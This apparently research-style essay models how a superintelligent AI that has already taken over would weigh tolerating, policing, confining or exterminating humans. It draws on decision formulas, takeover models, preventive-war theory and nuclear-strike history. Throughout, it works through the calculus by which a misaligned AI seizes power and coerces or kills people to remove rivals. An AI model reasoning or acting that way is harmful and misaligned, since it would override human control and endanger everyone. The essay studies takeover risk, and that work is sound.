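Spending is what the AI gives up to keep people alive and to guard against them. The residual risk, q, is the total chance, over the AI's whole future, that a rival seriously damages the AI under that restriction. L is the share of the AI's value that the rival would then destroy. H is the share of human interests that people lose, from 0 if they live freely and well to 1 if they are all dead. The weight w is how much the AI cares about humans. If w is one in a billion, the AI would sacrifice up to a billionth of everything else it values to save humans from losing everything. For the AI discussed earlier, which counted each human life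 as 1 and each star as 1,000, w is less than one in 100 trillion.

The AI should move to a harsher restriction whenever doing so reduces its spending and risk by more than w times the added human loss. An AI that values only human survival would set H to zero for lifelong imprisonment, so the following cases assume an AI that also values human freedom.

### Some worked cases

Suppose an incumbent AI already watches people for attempts to build AI and is deciding whether to confine them as well. Confinement would destroy half of what people care about, an added human loss of 0.5, and would not change the AI's spending.

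| Weight on humans (w) | Risk that confinement removes | Share a rival would destroy (L) | AI's gain from confining people | AI's loss from confining people | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Coerce |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Tolerate |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Tolerate |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Tolerate |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 1 | 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Coerce |

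The AI with a weight of one in a billion confines people if a rival could destroy everything, but leaves them alone if a rival could destroy only a thousandth of what the AI values. The AI with a weight of one in a thousand tolerates both of these rivals. But it confines people if doing so would remove a 1 percent chance of losing everything, as it might for a new incumbent with a thin lead. In that case it treats people the same way as the AI in the first row does, even though it cares about them a million times more.

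The weight at which the AI changes its mind is the risk removed, times L, divided by the added human loss. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the danger from humans at no more than one in a billion for a civilisation that was at least moderately advanced. If confinement removed all of that risk and a rival would destroy everything, the AI would need a weight of more than two in a billion to leave people free. Christiano thinks that human kindness towards weak agents is well over a millionth, which is at least 500 times that threshold. The trillionth that he takes to be Soares and Yudkowsky's upper limit would be 2,000 times too small. At this level of risk, whether people stay free therefore depends on whose estimate of kindness is right. If confinement removed a 1 percent risk instead, the AI would need a weight of 2 percent, and even a millionth would be far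 too little.

The formula leaves out the danger that a rival would pose to people. If the rival would kill everyone, preventing it is worth more to the incumbent, by w times the risk. This hardly matters while L is much larger than w. But if the incumbent is so strong that no rival could harm it, L is zero and w cancels out. The AI would then coerce people only if it expected the rival to harm them more than the coercion would. For example, a measure that destroyed half of what people care about would have to reduce the chance of their extinction by at least 50 percentage points. This holds however slightly the AI cares about people, provided that protecting them takes almost no resources.

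### How much the last step of coercion adds

Suppose that people left entirely free would have a 1 percent chance of building a rival that destroyed everything the incumbent AI valued. If a gentler measure would remove nearly all of that risk, the risk is a poor reason to lock people up, because locking them up could only remove what was left.

The next table gives invented figures for an incumbent with a strong lead. Its industry has already moved into space, so keeping people alive no longer delays it. In this example, a rival would destroy everything, so L is 1.

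| Restriction | Spending | Residual risk | Human loss | The AI chooses it if w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 100 | 0 | Above 0.2 |
| Light policing | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.05 | Between 2 in 10 billion and 0.2 |
| Confinement | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.5 | Between 2 in 100 billion and 2 in 10 billion |
| Killing everyone | 0 | 0 | 1 | Below 2 in 100 billion |

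Light policing is the best choice over a billionfold range of the weights an AI might give humans. Confinement would reduce the risk by only another nine in 100 billion, so an AI would have to be almost indifferent to humans to find it worthwhile. The original 1 percent risk matters only when an AI is deciding whether to police people at all, and an AI that gave humans a weight of more than a fifth would accept that risk rather than police them.

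This is the best argument that tiny care could be enough to keep people mostly free, but it depends entirely on effective policing, which a new incumbent might not have. Suppose its residual risk is 1 percent under the best policing it can manage, 0.1 percent under confinement, and zero if it kills everyone, with the same human losses as before. It would need a weight above 2 percent to stop at policing. Below 0.2 percent it would kill everyone, assuming it could do so without provoking a war it might lose.

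An incumbent AI might also doubt its own estimates. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that all its police share a flaw that somebody will find and use. If confinement would still hold people when the police failed, it would remove that risk, and the AI would need a weight of about two in a million to leave people free. If the same flaw would also let people escape, confinement would remove none of the extra risk, and the doubt would be no reason to coerce anyone. An AI with such doubts would therefore have more reason to take away people's chips than to send more police of the same kind.

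The AI could also confine people temporarily. Suppose it confines them for 1,000 years while its lead grows, then frees them for the five billion years that the Sun has left. If every year of human life counts equally, people lose about one part in five million of what they could have had. For an AI that cared about humans as much as everything else put together, that would be about one part in ten million of everything it values. Even that AI would confine people if this removed more than a one-in-ten-million chance of losing everything.

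Temporary confinement would also save some people whom the AI would otherwise kill. With the new incumbent's figures, an AI with a weight of 0.15 percent would kill everyone if the only alternative were to confine them forever, but would spare them if it could free them later. This holds only if the AI cares about humanity's long future. If it cared only about the people alive today and couldn't extend their lives, 1,000 years of confinement would outlast them, so the AI would consider it no better than permanent confinement.

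### Saving people from industry and from insecurity

The formula helps to explain why Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects that a very small motivation to spare people would protect them from industrial expansion, but probably not from AIs securing their power. An AI with a weight of one in a billion would accept a delay of up to about five years to save everyone. Greenblatt thinks a month would probably be enough, so people would be safe from industrial expansion. But the same AI would kill everyone if this improved its chance of keeping all it had by more than one in a billion, and killing everyone might improve its chance by much more than that if humans could still threaten it.

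Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and perhaps a 30 percent chance that they would have a large one, which he defines as more than a thousandth. He thinks a large motivation would probably overcome the impatience, competition and neglect that could defeat a small one. He therefore lowers his estimate of the chance that such problems are decisive from 20 percent to 15 percent. Overall, he gives about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

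He separately guesses that, if industry doesn't wipe people out, the struggle for power would kill about a quarter of them on average and everyone in about 5 percent of cases. He thinks the toll could be far from that average, with the AIs killing most people or almost nobody. He expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, because they would find it harder to make victory nearly certain without killing people.

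By the formula, a motivation of just over a thousandth would do little to restrain a weak AI, because it would stop the AI from killing everyone only if killing them improved its chance of keeping power by less than about a tenth of a percentage point. Greenblatt's example of a motivation that could greatly reduce these deaths is much stronger, with human survival among the AI's top priorities. His 30 percent is therefore probably too high as an estimate of the chance that AIs would care enough to spare people who threatened them.

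His 85 percent also includes AIs that would keep humans alive for a reward from someone else, such as aliens they might meet later, rather than out of kindness. Whoever gave the reward might not offer more for humans who were free, so an AI with this motive could earn it while keeping people in cages. In general, an AI has to care more about humans to leave them free than to leave them alive. Confining people would remove most of the danger that killing them would, and would harm them less, so an AI that cared about them a moderate amount would confine them.

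Killing people can also make an AI less secure. Greenblatt notes that an AI might want to keep human allies for a while. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that humans would fight back rather than let industry kill them as a by-product, and he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If he is right, an AI might not be able to expand industry in ways that endanger people without starting a fight over power. An AI that cared slightly about humans would then have a further reason to slow down, since doing so would avoid the fight as well as the deaths.

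### A model of when an AI would confront humans

Most formal work on AI incentives concerns the earlier decision of whether to take over. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* breaks the incentive to take over into five factors. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) reduces the decision to a formula that can also help analyze the choice facing an AI that has already taken over.

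In Saklakov's model, an AI under human control earns a reward of 1 in every period that it runs. In each period, humans permanently shut it down with probability p. The AI discounts the future by a factor γ, so a reward t periods away counts for γᵗ. If it never resists, it is still running after t periods with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, and its expected discounted reward totals 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

Alternatively, the AI can take over. This always works, but the AI earns nothing in the period when it does so and also pays a one-time cost C, for example in damaged equipment. It then runs for ever without any danger of shutdown, so the plan is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. The AI gains by taking over if C is less than

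C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, C* is 99 − 50.25, or about 48.7 periods of reward. That is nearly half of the 100 periods' worth the AI would expect if it could never be shut down. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown, C* is only about 3.7 periods. With a discount factor of 0.5, the AI would not take over even if the chance of shutdown were 50 percent and C were zero, because it puts too much weight on the one period of reward it would miss.

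Saklakov considers two kinds of AI. A misaligned AI counts only practical losses in C, while an aligned AI considers harming humans so bad that C is effectively infinite. He acknowledges that an AI might be mostly aligned, but does not model one that cares slightly about humans. He also models the threat as shutdown, which an incumbent AI no longer has to fear from humans directly.

The model needs three changes to fit an incumbent. First, p becomes the hazard rate for a damaging attack by a rival, which permanently destroys a share L of the AI's reward. Secondly, taking over becomes coercing people so thoroughly that the hazard disappears. An incumbent could do this without stopping its other work, so it doesn't miss a period's reward. Finally, C has to include the AI's concern for people. It is convenient to divide everything by 1/(1 − γ), the value of a future with no rival in it. The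 incumbent then coerces people if

L·γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)) > K + w·ΔH

where K is the practical cost of coercion, as a share of the AI's value, and ΔH is the added human loss. The fraction γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)) does the work that q did in the simpler formula, but gives less weight to later dangers.

With Saklakov's figures of 0.99 and 1 percent, the fraction is almost exactly half. If a rival would destroy everything the AI valued, and coercion would take away half of what people care about but have no practical drawbacks, the AI would need a weight of about 1 to leave people free. It would have to care about humans as much as everything else combined. If a rival would destroy only a thousandth of what the AI valued, a weight of one in a thousand would be enough.

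A 1 percent hazard in every period is very high for an incumbent that has had time to prepare. Suppose instead that the hazard is one in a trillion a year and a rival would destroy everything. The impatient AI from earlier, which discounted the future at 3 percent a year, would leave people free if the weight it gave them were above about seven in 100 billion. The very patient AI, which discounted the future at one part in a billion a year, would do so only if that weight were above about 0.2 percent.

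In Saklakov's model, the AI confronts humans immediately or never, because its situation doesn't change while it waits. He notes that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting made a takeover easier. If an incumbent AI's lead is growing, toleration becomes safer over time, so temporary restriction can be better than either confronting humans immediately or never confronting them.

### AIs that can have enough

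All these calculations assume that an AI loses value in proportion to the resources it loses. An AI with bounded goals, which could be fully satisfied, would lose little value by giving up spare resources, but it could still lose everything to a rival.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have goals of this kind, so that a misaligned AI would prefer a likely small payment to a risky rebellion. The proposed utility function is u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx), where x is the AI's wealth and α sets how quickly additional wealth loses value to it. The function rises steeply at first and never goes above 1. If α is 0.01 per dollar, the AI prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of owning the universe. Forethought concedes that payment might not restrain an AI that was nearly certain to win. The proposal comes too late to prevent a rebellion by an incumbent AI,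 which has already won, but the shape of the incumbent's utility function would still affect how it treated humans.

Suppose x is the share of the reachable universe that an incumbent holds, and α is 100. Giving up half of the universe would lower its utility by about two parts in 10²². A one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would lower its expected utility by a billionth, a loss five trillion times larger. For an AI whose utility was proportional to its resources, giving up half of the universe would instead be 500 million times worse than taking the risk. So an incumbent with bounded goals might devote ten billion galaxies to making people happy and still refuse to let anyone own a computer that could train a rival.

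In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would have bounded goals. A person can have enough oxygen and still want to keep improving the world, and an AI with many goals would want the whole universe if even one of them could never be satisfied. They add that even an AI that wanted only to keep one car painted red could keep building defences in case somebody tried to paint it blue.

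The red-car AI could devote enormous resources to those defences, however, which could be good for people. An incumbent that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would hesitate to use a thousandth of the universe to protect against a one-in-a-billion risk, but one with bounded goals could use half of the universe with little loss to those goals. If defences could make a rival harmless, the red-car AI would have little reason to restrict anyone. But if they couldn't, for example because a rival might find an attack that nothing could stop, the extra resources would not be a substitute for coercion.

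Spare resources would also protect the AI from partial damage. In the example with α at 100, a rival that destroyed half of the universe would hurt the AI no more than giving that half away, so L would be close to zero. If the AI kept reserves in distant galaxies, it could lose the Milky Way to a rival and still keep almost everything it cared about. Forethought makes a similar point about AIs that are deciding whether to rebel. The risk-averse AIs it describes care almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it, and in one example they prefer a 10.2 percent chance of softening one to a 10 percent chance of preventing it. An incumbent with distant reserves could regard a human-built rival as a catastrophe that it had already softened. A new incumbent with all its computers on Earth would have no such reserves, so its bounded goals would not make a rival more tolerable.

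The reserves would be less reassuring if a rival could leave the AI worse off than having nothing. Forethought's utility function has an upper limit but no lower one. In its example, an AI likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. The AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of a world with 2,000 red ones and no blue. To this AI, such a world is about 485 million times as bad as the best possible world is good. If a rival would create that world, L is 485 million instead of 1. The AI would then confine people to remove a one-in-a-billion risk unless it cared about them almost as much as everything else it valued.

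Caring about humans would not necessarily make such an AI gentler. Forethought also considers a risk-averse AI that values only human welfare, and warns that it might try to drive humanity extinct to avoid a tiny risk of an even worse fate. An incumbent AI that cared slightly about people in this risk-averse way might see the chance that a rival would torture them as a stronger reason to end the human race than any danger to the incumbent.

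## Whether restriction provokes resistance and more coercion

The comparisons so far gave each restriction a fixed residual risk, which assumes that people would behave the same way under all of them. But people often resist restrictions. If a restriction led more people to try to build a rival AI, the incumbent might respond with harsher restrictions, and an AI that had meant only to ration chips could end up confining everybody.

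### From rationed chips to confinement

Suppose an incumbent AI limits the computing power each town may own and otherwise leaves people alone. Most people comply. A few hide old chips, some to train a rival and many more to do research or because they resent the limit. The incumbent discovers one hidden cluster and can't tell how many others it has missed, so it starts inspecting homes and listening to conversations. This bothers people who didn't mind the chip limit. Some begin to see a rival AI as the only way to get their privacy back, and they help the people hiding chips. The incumbent then finds more plots and moves the residents of the most rebellious towns to places without workshops. Their relatives elsewhere now have a stronger reason to resist than anyone had at the start.

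In this story the incumbent treats hidden chips as a sign of danger, but harmless people would also have reasons to hide things. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, proves a similar result for the reverse case, in which humans are still in charge and would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and can hide their ability easily enough, all of them hide it, including those that wish humans well. By the same reasoning, if an incumbent restricted all good programmers, they would pretend to be bad at programming whatever they were planning. Mohseni recommends that humans not base the decision to halt an AI on its capability alone. An incumbent could follow the same advice by restricting people for what they tried to build rather than for what they knew.

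People might also resist a mild limit because they expected worse to follow. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The political scientist James Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that the Finns feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and that this may have helped cause a war neither side wanted. People who had to hand over their chips would be in a similar position, since each chip they gave up would leave them less able to refuse the next demand. Even an incumbent that meant its first limit to be its last would have trouble convincing them.

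### When the cycle stops

A stricter limit reduces the chance that each attempt to build a rival leads to serious damage, but it may also increase the number of attempts. It makes the incumbent safer only if the chance falls by a larger factor than the number of attempts rises. For example, if a limit cuts the chance to a fifth of its previous level and doubles the attempts, the hazard rate falls by 60 percent. If it cuts the chance to a quarter and provokes ten times as many attempts, the hazard rate rises to two and a half times what it was.

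The figures in this table are invented, to show a case where resistance grows faster with each step.

| Restriction | Attempts per year | Chance that an attempt does serious damage | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in chips | 10 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Constant police | 40 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 250 million |
| Ceiling on technology | 200 | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 250 million |
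| Confinement | 2,000 | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 100 million |

In this example, a cautious AI would stop at constant policing even if it cared nothing about people's freedom, because the technology ceiling would make it no safer and confinement would make it less safe. But killing everyone would reduce the number of attempts to zero. The prospect of resistance therefore protects people better from moderate coercion than from extermination, and an AI that cared about them very little might go straight from policing them to killing them.

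The cycle would run away only if the incumbent kept reacting to new attempts without allowing for the resistance its restrictions caused. Suppose it adds c units of restriction for every extra attempt it discovers, and each unit provokes b further attempts. One unexpected attempt then leads to bc more, those lead to (bc)² more, and so on. If bc is less than 1, the total settles at 1/(1 − bc), which is two attempts when bc is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If bc is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until the incumbent has no harsher measure left.

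A superintelligence should be able to foresee this cycle of resistance and coercion and stop escalating. But it could have difficulty working out how much of the resistance it had caused. A sudden increase in plots to build a rival might be a reaction to its latest measure, or it might come from a new training method that would have spread anyway. The incumbent should relax the measure if it provoked the plots, but might need to tighten it if the training method was responsible.

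Expectations can also start a conflict. Saklakov describes a game between an AI and human authorities in which both peace and war are stable, because each side prefers peace if it expects peace but attacks if it expects an attack. Under his takeover formula, described earlier, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would accept losing about 49 periods' worth of reward to take over if its chance of being shut down were 1 percent per period, and about 90 if the chance were 10 percent. After a takeover, people could no longer shut the AI down, but those who expected to be confined anyway would have less to lose by building a rival immediately.

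Fearon doubts that a small number of states would fight merely because they failed to coordinate on peace, since they could talk to each other. An incumbent AI could talk to everyone on Earth at once, but it would need billions of people to keep the peace, and a small group could break it.

### A promise that humans cannot make

Humans could avoid this resistance and coercion by making a believable promise never to build a rival AI. That is difficult because of a *commitment problem*, which arises when one side cannot make a believable promise not to use power it may gain later. Fearon uses this problem to explain preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger.

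In Fearon's model, two states repeatedly divide something they both want, and one of them is about to become more powerful. War would waste resources, so there is always some lasting division that both would prefer to fighting. But once the rising state is stronger it can demand more, and nobody can force it to keep to the earlier terms. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has the advantage, even if neither state misjudges the other or becomes more aggressive. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept from a stronger rival, and need not fear a later attack. An incumbent AI could likewise restrict people who would never start a war, if it expected them to use a rival AI to bargain for a few billion galaxies.

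Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple version of the condition. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ, and a war would destroy a fraction d of what the two sides are dividing. If both are very patient, the declining side attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy 10 percent, the declining side attacks over a shift of more than about 11 percentage points. If an incumbent could subdue humanity and lose only a billionth of what it valued, a shift of slightly more than one in a billion would be enough. Caring about people works roughly like an increase in d, the share lost to conflict, because the incumbent would lose more by coercing them.

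Powell shows that a commitment problem leads to an early attack only if the shift in power is rapid as well as large, because when power shifts slowly the two sides can keep adjusting their bargain. An incumbent AI that could detect every project in time could leave people free and stop only the projects that became dangerous. If it thought it might miss a dangerous project, it would have reason to act before any threat existed. A rival AI could be hard to catch because it might be harmless until its training was nearly finished and very dangerous a few days later.

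Humans would find it unusually hard to make a binding promise, partly because they would have billions of years in which to change their minds. Nearly everyone now living might sincerely agree never to build a rival AI and still be unable to bind their grandchildren, or a secret group that never agreed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a related problem, which they call type shift. The United States might want to assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but new officials can replace the ones who made that promise, and those who stay in office can change their minds.

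The theory may fit an incumbent AI less well than it fits states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs about as powerful as humanity, with the AIs as the rising side. He leaves out dramatically stronger AIs, because they would lose so little by fighting that they would have no need to bargain. An incumbent with a vast lead would be in that position. The waste of war gives states a reason to seek a deal, but an incumbent that coerced people would mainly lose whatever it cared about in them. A believable human promise would therefore matter mostly to an AI that already preferred to leave people free.

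Goldstein also quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the challenger is unlikely to overtake the leading power. By that argument, an AI would have much less reason to attack humans who had only one planet and few chips, though a rival AI they built might do serious damage without overtaking it.

Powell describes another motive for attacking that does not depend on a shift in power. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient sides prefers war if fighting would destroy less than they are spending on arms. An incumbent might similarly kill everyone to avoid having to guard them forever. But if guarding them took a trillionth of its resources, it would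 kill them for this reason alone only if its weight on humans were below about a trillionth.

### What could replace the promise

A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon mentions European powers that gained territory and let their rivals make matching gains. People could similarly give up strength by closing chip factories or accepting controls in every computer. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes a promise difficult or impossible to break later. If everyone agreed to such a step, the incumbent would have its restriction without coercing anyone. If some people refused, it would have to decide what to do about them.

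The incumbent would also have to check that people were keeping the agreement. Patell and Guest explain that a country would have to show its rivals that the AIs they knew about could not be used against them, and that it had no secret ones. Proving that something doesn't exist can require intrusive searches. An incumbent would be a much better inspector than any government, but close inspection might itself provoke resistance. People might object less if the inspectors were AIs that reported violations and erased everything else, provided they believed that the AIs did so.

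Spending money to show good faith would prove little because, as Patell and Guest point out, a state planning to exploit an overwhelming advantage would gladly pay up front to avoid an attack while it prepared. They think a deposit is more promising, because whoever makes the promise loses the deposit by breaking it. For example, an incumbent AI could set aside a large inheritance for each town and cancel it if the residents trained a forbidden AI. Most people would not risk a thousand years of comfortable life for a small chance of defeating a superintelligence, and they would have a reason to report neighbours who tried.

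The deposit would not restrain a group that expected to win, because a victorious rival could give its makers whatever they had forfeited. It might also embitter people who lost their inheritance for something their neighbours did. And if only one person in a billion turned down every offer, eight people would still want to build a rival. But they would have no chips and their neighbours would be watching them, so they would be far less dangerous than a resentful population. Inducements could therefore greatly reduce the number of attempts, even if they could not replace a promise from everyone.

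### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have faced a similar decision when their enemies came close to building nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, finds more than a dozen times between 1941 and the early 2010s when attackers targeted nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars that had already started. States considered many other attacks but did not carry them out.

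In the early 1960s, President Kennedy considered destroying China's nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs, but the United States did not attack. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the expected military toll. A 1964 State Department study also argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify great risks. China tested its first bomb that October, and the United States has tolerated a nuclear-armed China ever since.

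In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which France had supplied for peaceful purposes and which international inspectors monitored. The raid may have strengthened Iraq's determination to build a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in a 2011 article that it led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, though by a slower and more difficult technical route. If she is right, the attack reduced the chance that an attempt would succeed but provoked a more serious attempt.

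Iraq's later history looks even more like the feared cycle. Fuhrmann recounts that American bombers missed some nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War because the United States didn't know about them. Iraq then had to accept intrusive inspections, and when it failed to cooperate fully, the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant in 1993. But the 1991 war happened because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, so Iraq's secret nuclear work cannot explain all of the escalation.

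The strikes on Iran also had a mixed result. Israel and the United States began bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and badly damaged its enrichment plants. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who lost track of enough highly enriched uranium to supply several bombs if enriched further. The strikes reduced what Iran could do at known sites but made it harder to discover what it was doing elsewhere.

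Coercion has also spread from buildings to people. According to an article from Georgia Tech, at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to hold back nine national nuclear programmes. But an attack does not always start a cycle of resistance and more coercion. After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not rebuild it. These cases make it plausible that restriction can provoke resistance, but there are too few to show how often it does, and states usually attack the programmes they already consider most determined.

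### Why states held back

Fear of the consequences seems to have stopped several attacks. Besides the Chinese case, Fuhrmann describes how the United States decided against bombing North Korea in 1994, partly because of the likely military costs. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute, partly because India feared international condemnation. In 2007 President George W. Bush thought American aircraft could easily destroy the Syrian reactor, but he refused Israel's request to bomb it because he expected a severe political reaction.

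Statistical evidence suggests that these fears matter less. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Their results challenge the view that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation deters states. States were influenced more by whether they believed that the other country might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive, and those that felt seriously threatened would accept serious consequences. However, the data include attacks that states only considered, so these fears could still have stopped leaders from ordering attacks they had planned, as seems to have happened in Washington and New Delhi.

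An incumbent AI with a vast lead would have little retaliation to fear and no other countries to condemn it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain why the United States and China might not go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy the other side's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. None of this would restrain the incumbent. Its existence would prove that superintelligence is possible, and it could probably destroy any human project it found.

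The incumbent would need some other reason for restraint. The stakes might be low, as the State Department thought they were in China's case. States also tolerate nuclear programmes when they don't expect the weapons to threaten them. Fuhrmann notes that the United States would never have bombed British facilities in the early 1950s, and that Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone although their relations were far from friendly. But Britain was an ally whose government could be held responsible for the country's actions, and an incumbent could hardly be as confident about every future human group.

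In Mohseni's model, humans whom an AI neither needs nor cares about can stay as well off as they were before AI only if they can inflict losses on it that exceed the share of resources they require. Mohseni therefore advises people to preserve their ability to inflict such losses. After a takeover, this advice could backfire. The ability to hurt the AI in power protects people only if the AI can't remove that ability before they use it. Otherwise, it gives the AI a motive to attack first. A hidden network of chips might be too weak to deter the AI but worrying enough to make it search every home, just as a nuclear programme can invite attack before it has produced a weapon that could deter one.

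Mohseni also argues that, as AIs become more capable, they would need to be almost perfectly aligned to keep humans as well off as before, if the AIs' goals are insatiable. This seems to contradict the view that slight care could be enough, but the conclusion depends on how much humans need. For an AI that has no use for humans, the required degree of alignment is at least

κx/(κx + b)

where κ is what the AI could produce with all resources, x is the share humans need, and b is their welfare before AI, which Mohseni sets at about 0.63. If κ is 1,000 and humans need half of everything, the answer is above 99.8 percent. If they need only a billionth, the minimum is less than two parts in a million. Mohseni accepts that growth can make humans cheap to satisfy, and that an AI able to get what it wants without taking anything from them could leave them alone. But free humans would still have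 the ability to build a rival, which the incumbent might want to take away even if it had no use for their land or energy.

### What could keep coercion from rising

The incumbent could make itself safer in ways that gave people nothing to resist. If it moved its industry to distant stars and improved its defences, an attempt to build a rival would be less likely to hurt it, and no one on Earth would lose any freedom. In the table above, constant policing left a one in 250 million chance of serious damage each year, which would make such damage practically certain over the five billion years the Sun has left. If a growing lead cut that yearly chance by 90% every thousand years, the chance of serious damage over the whole future would be less than two in a million.

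Generous living standards would also reduce resistance by giving people more to lose. An incumbent AI could provide excellent medicine, long lives and large homes without supplying chips that could train a rival. This would do little to win over people who objected to the incumbent's rule itself, and greater wealth might give them more resources to use against it.

Limits that people hardly notice, such as controls that block only large training runs, should provoke little resistance. The incumbent could hide the controls altogether, but then people who discovered them might wonder what else it was hiding. A publicly disclosed limit with a clear boundary would anger more people at first, but they would know how to avoid crossing it.

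Resistance could also fade because people gave up hope, which would be worse. If the police caught every conspirator for several generations, few people might still try to resist, and attempts would become rarer as control became tighter. The cycle of resistance and coercion would then settle with people under very strict control. An incumbent AI that cared little about freedom might prefer this outcome to a milder one with more attempts, so a lack of resistance would not be good evidence that the AI ruled gently.

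Even if the incumbent AI provoked no one, free humans could probably threaten it for as long as they existed, because some might want a rival AI for reasons unrelated to how it treated them. The total risk could still stay small until the incumbent's defences stopped improving and the yearly risk levelled off. By then, it might have watched free people for a million years without suffering serious damage. That record would be better evidence than a promise, but on its own it would show with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly risk was below about three in a million. An AI planning for billions of years would need to know that the risk was thousands of times lower.

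## When several AIs hold power together

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs that had already divided everything within reach would be no more willing than a single AI to share it with a newcomer. If ten equal AIs admitted an eleventh on equal terms, each would lose about 9 percent of what it owned. Yudkowsky and Soares are responding to people who hope that a balance between several superintelligences would stop any one from dominating the world.

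The argument is convincing about what the members would want. But a newcomer gets a share only if it is strong enough to demand one, and ten AIs acting together could defeat a rival that might threaten any one of them alone. They would be more vulnerable if divided, because a newcomer too weak to fight all ten could still give one faction an advantage over another.

Humans could be powerless under such a coalition even if no single AI ruled. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which have little power relative to humans even though no one person or institution runs the world. AIs that agree to keep newcomers out may still disagree about how harshly to treat humans to achieve this.

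### Ten incumbents, three of which care

Suppose ten incumbents own two billion galaxies each, for a total of 20 billion, which is Ord's count of all the galaxies within reach. Seven care nothing about humans. The other three give humans a weight of one in ten million, so each would give up 200 of its galaxies to keep humans from losing everything. The ten already police people lightly, and the total remaining chance that humans build a rival that destroys everything is one in a billion. The expected loss is therefore 20 galaxies, or two for each incumbent.

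Because the AIs share the loss, each has less reason to spend resources preventing it. Suppose better policing could remove the whole risk but would take resources equivalent to five galaxies. The ten AIs would gain by building it together, but none would gain enough safety to justify building it alone, so each might wait for another to do it. When a precaution takes a lot of resources, people tend to be less restricted under several AIs than under a single incumbent.

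Confinement is different because it needs so few resources. At the earlier figure of one part in ten trillion, it would take the equivalent of a five-hundredth of a galaxy. Any of the seven could confine humanity alone and would expect to save two galaxies by doing so. If confinement destroyed half of what people care about, each of the three would consider it as bad as losing 100 galaxies. But unless the three intervened, the least tolerant incumbent would decide whether humanity was confined.

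Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, describes the same problem in climate policy. Putting reflective particles in the stratosphere to cool the planet is so cheap that one state could do it alone if it thought it was in danger. He calls this a free-driver problem, unlike the free-rider problem, in which too little gets done because everyone leaves the expense to others. The ten incumbents would have both problems. They would do too little policing because it takes a lot of effort, and they would use too much coercion because it is easy.

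Weitzman's remedy is to require a supermajority vote. The table applies several rules to the example, in which an incumbent prefers confinement if the weight it places on humans is below two in a billion.

| How the ten decide | Weight on humans that settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any member may coerce humans alone | The lowest, which is 0 | Confinement |
| Coercion needs six votes | The sixth lowest, which is 0 | Confinement |
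| Coercion needs eight votes | The eighth lowest, 1 in 10 million | Light policing |
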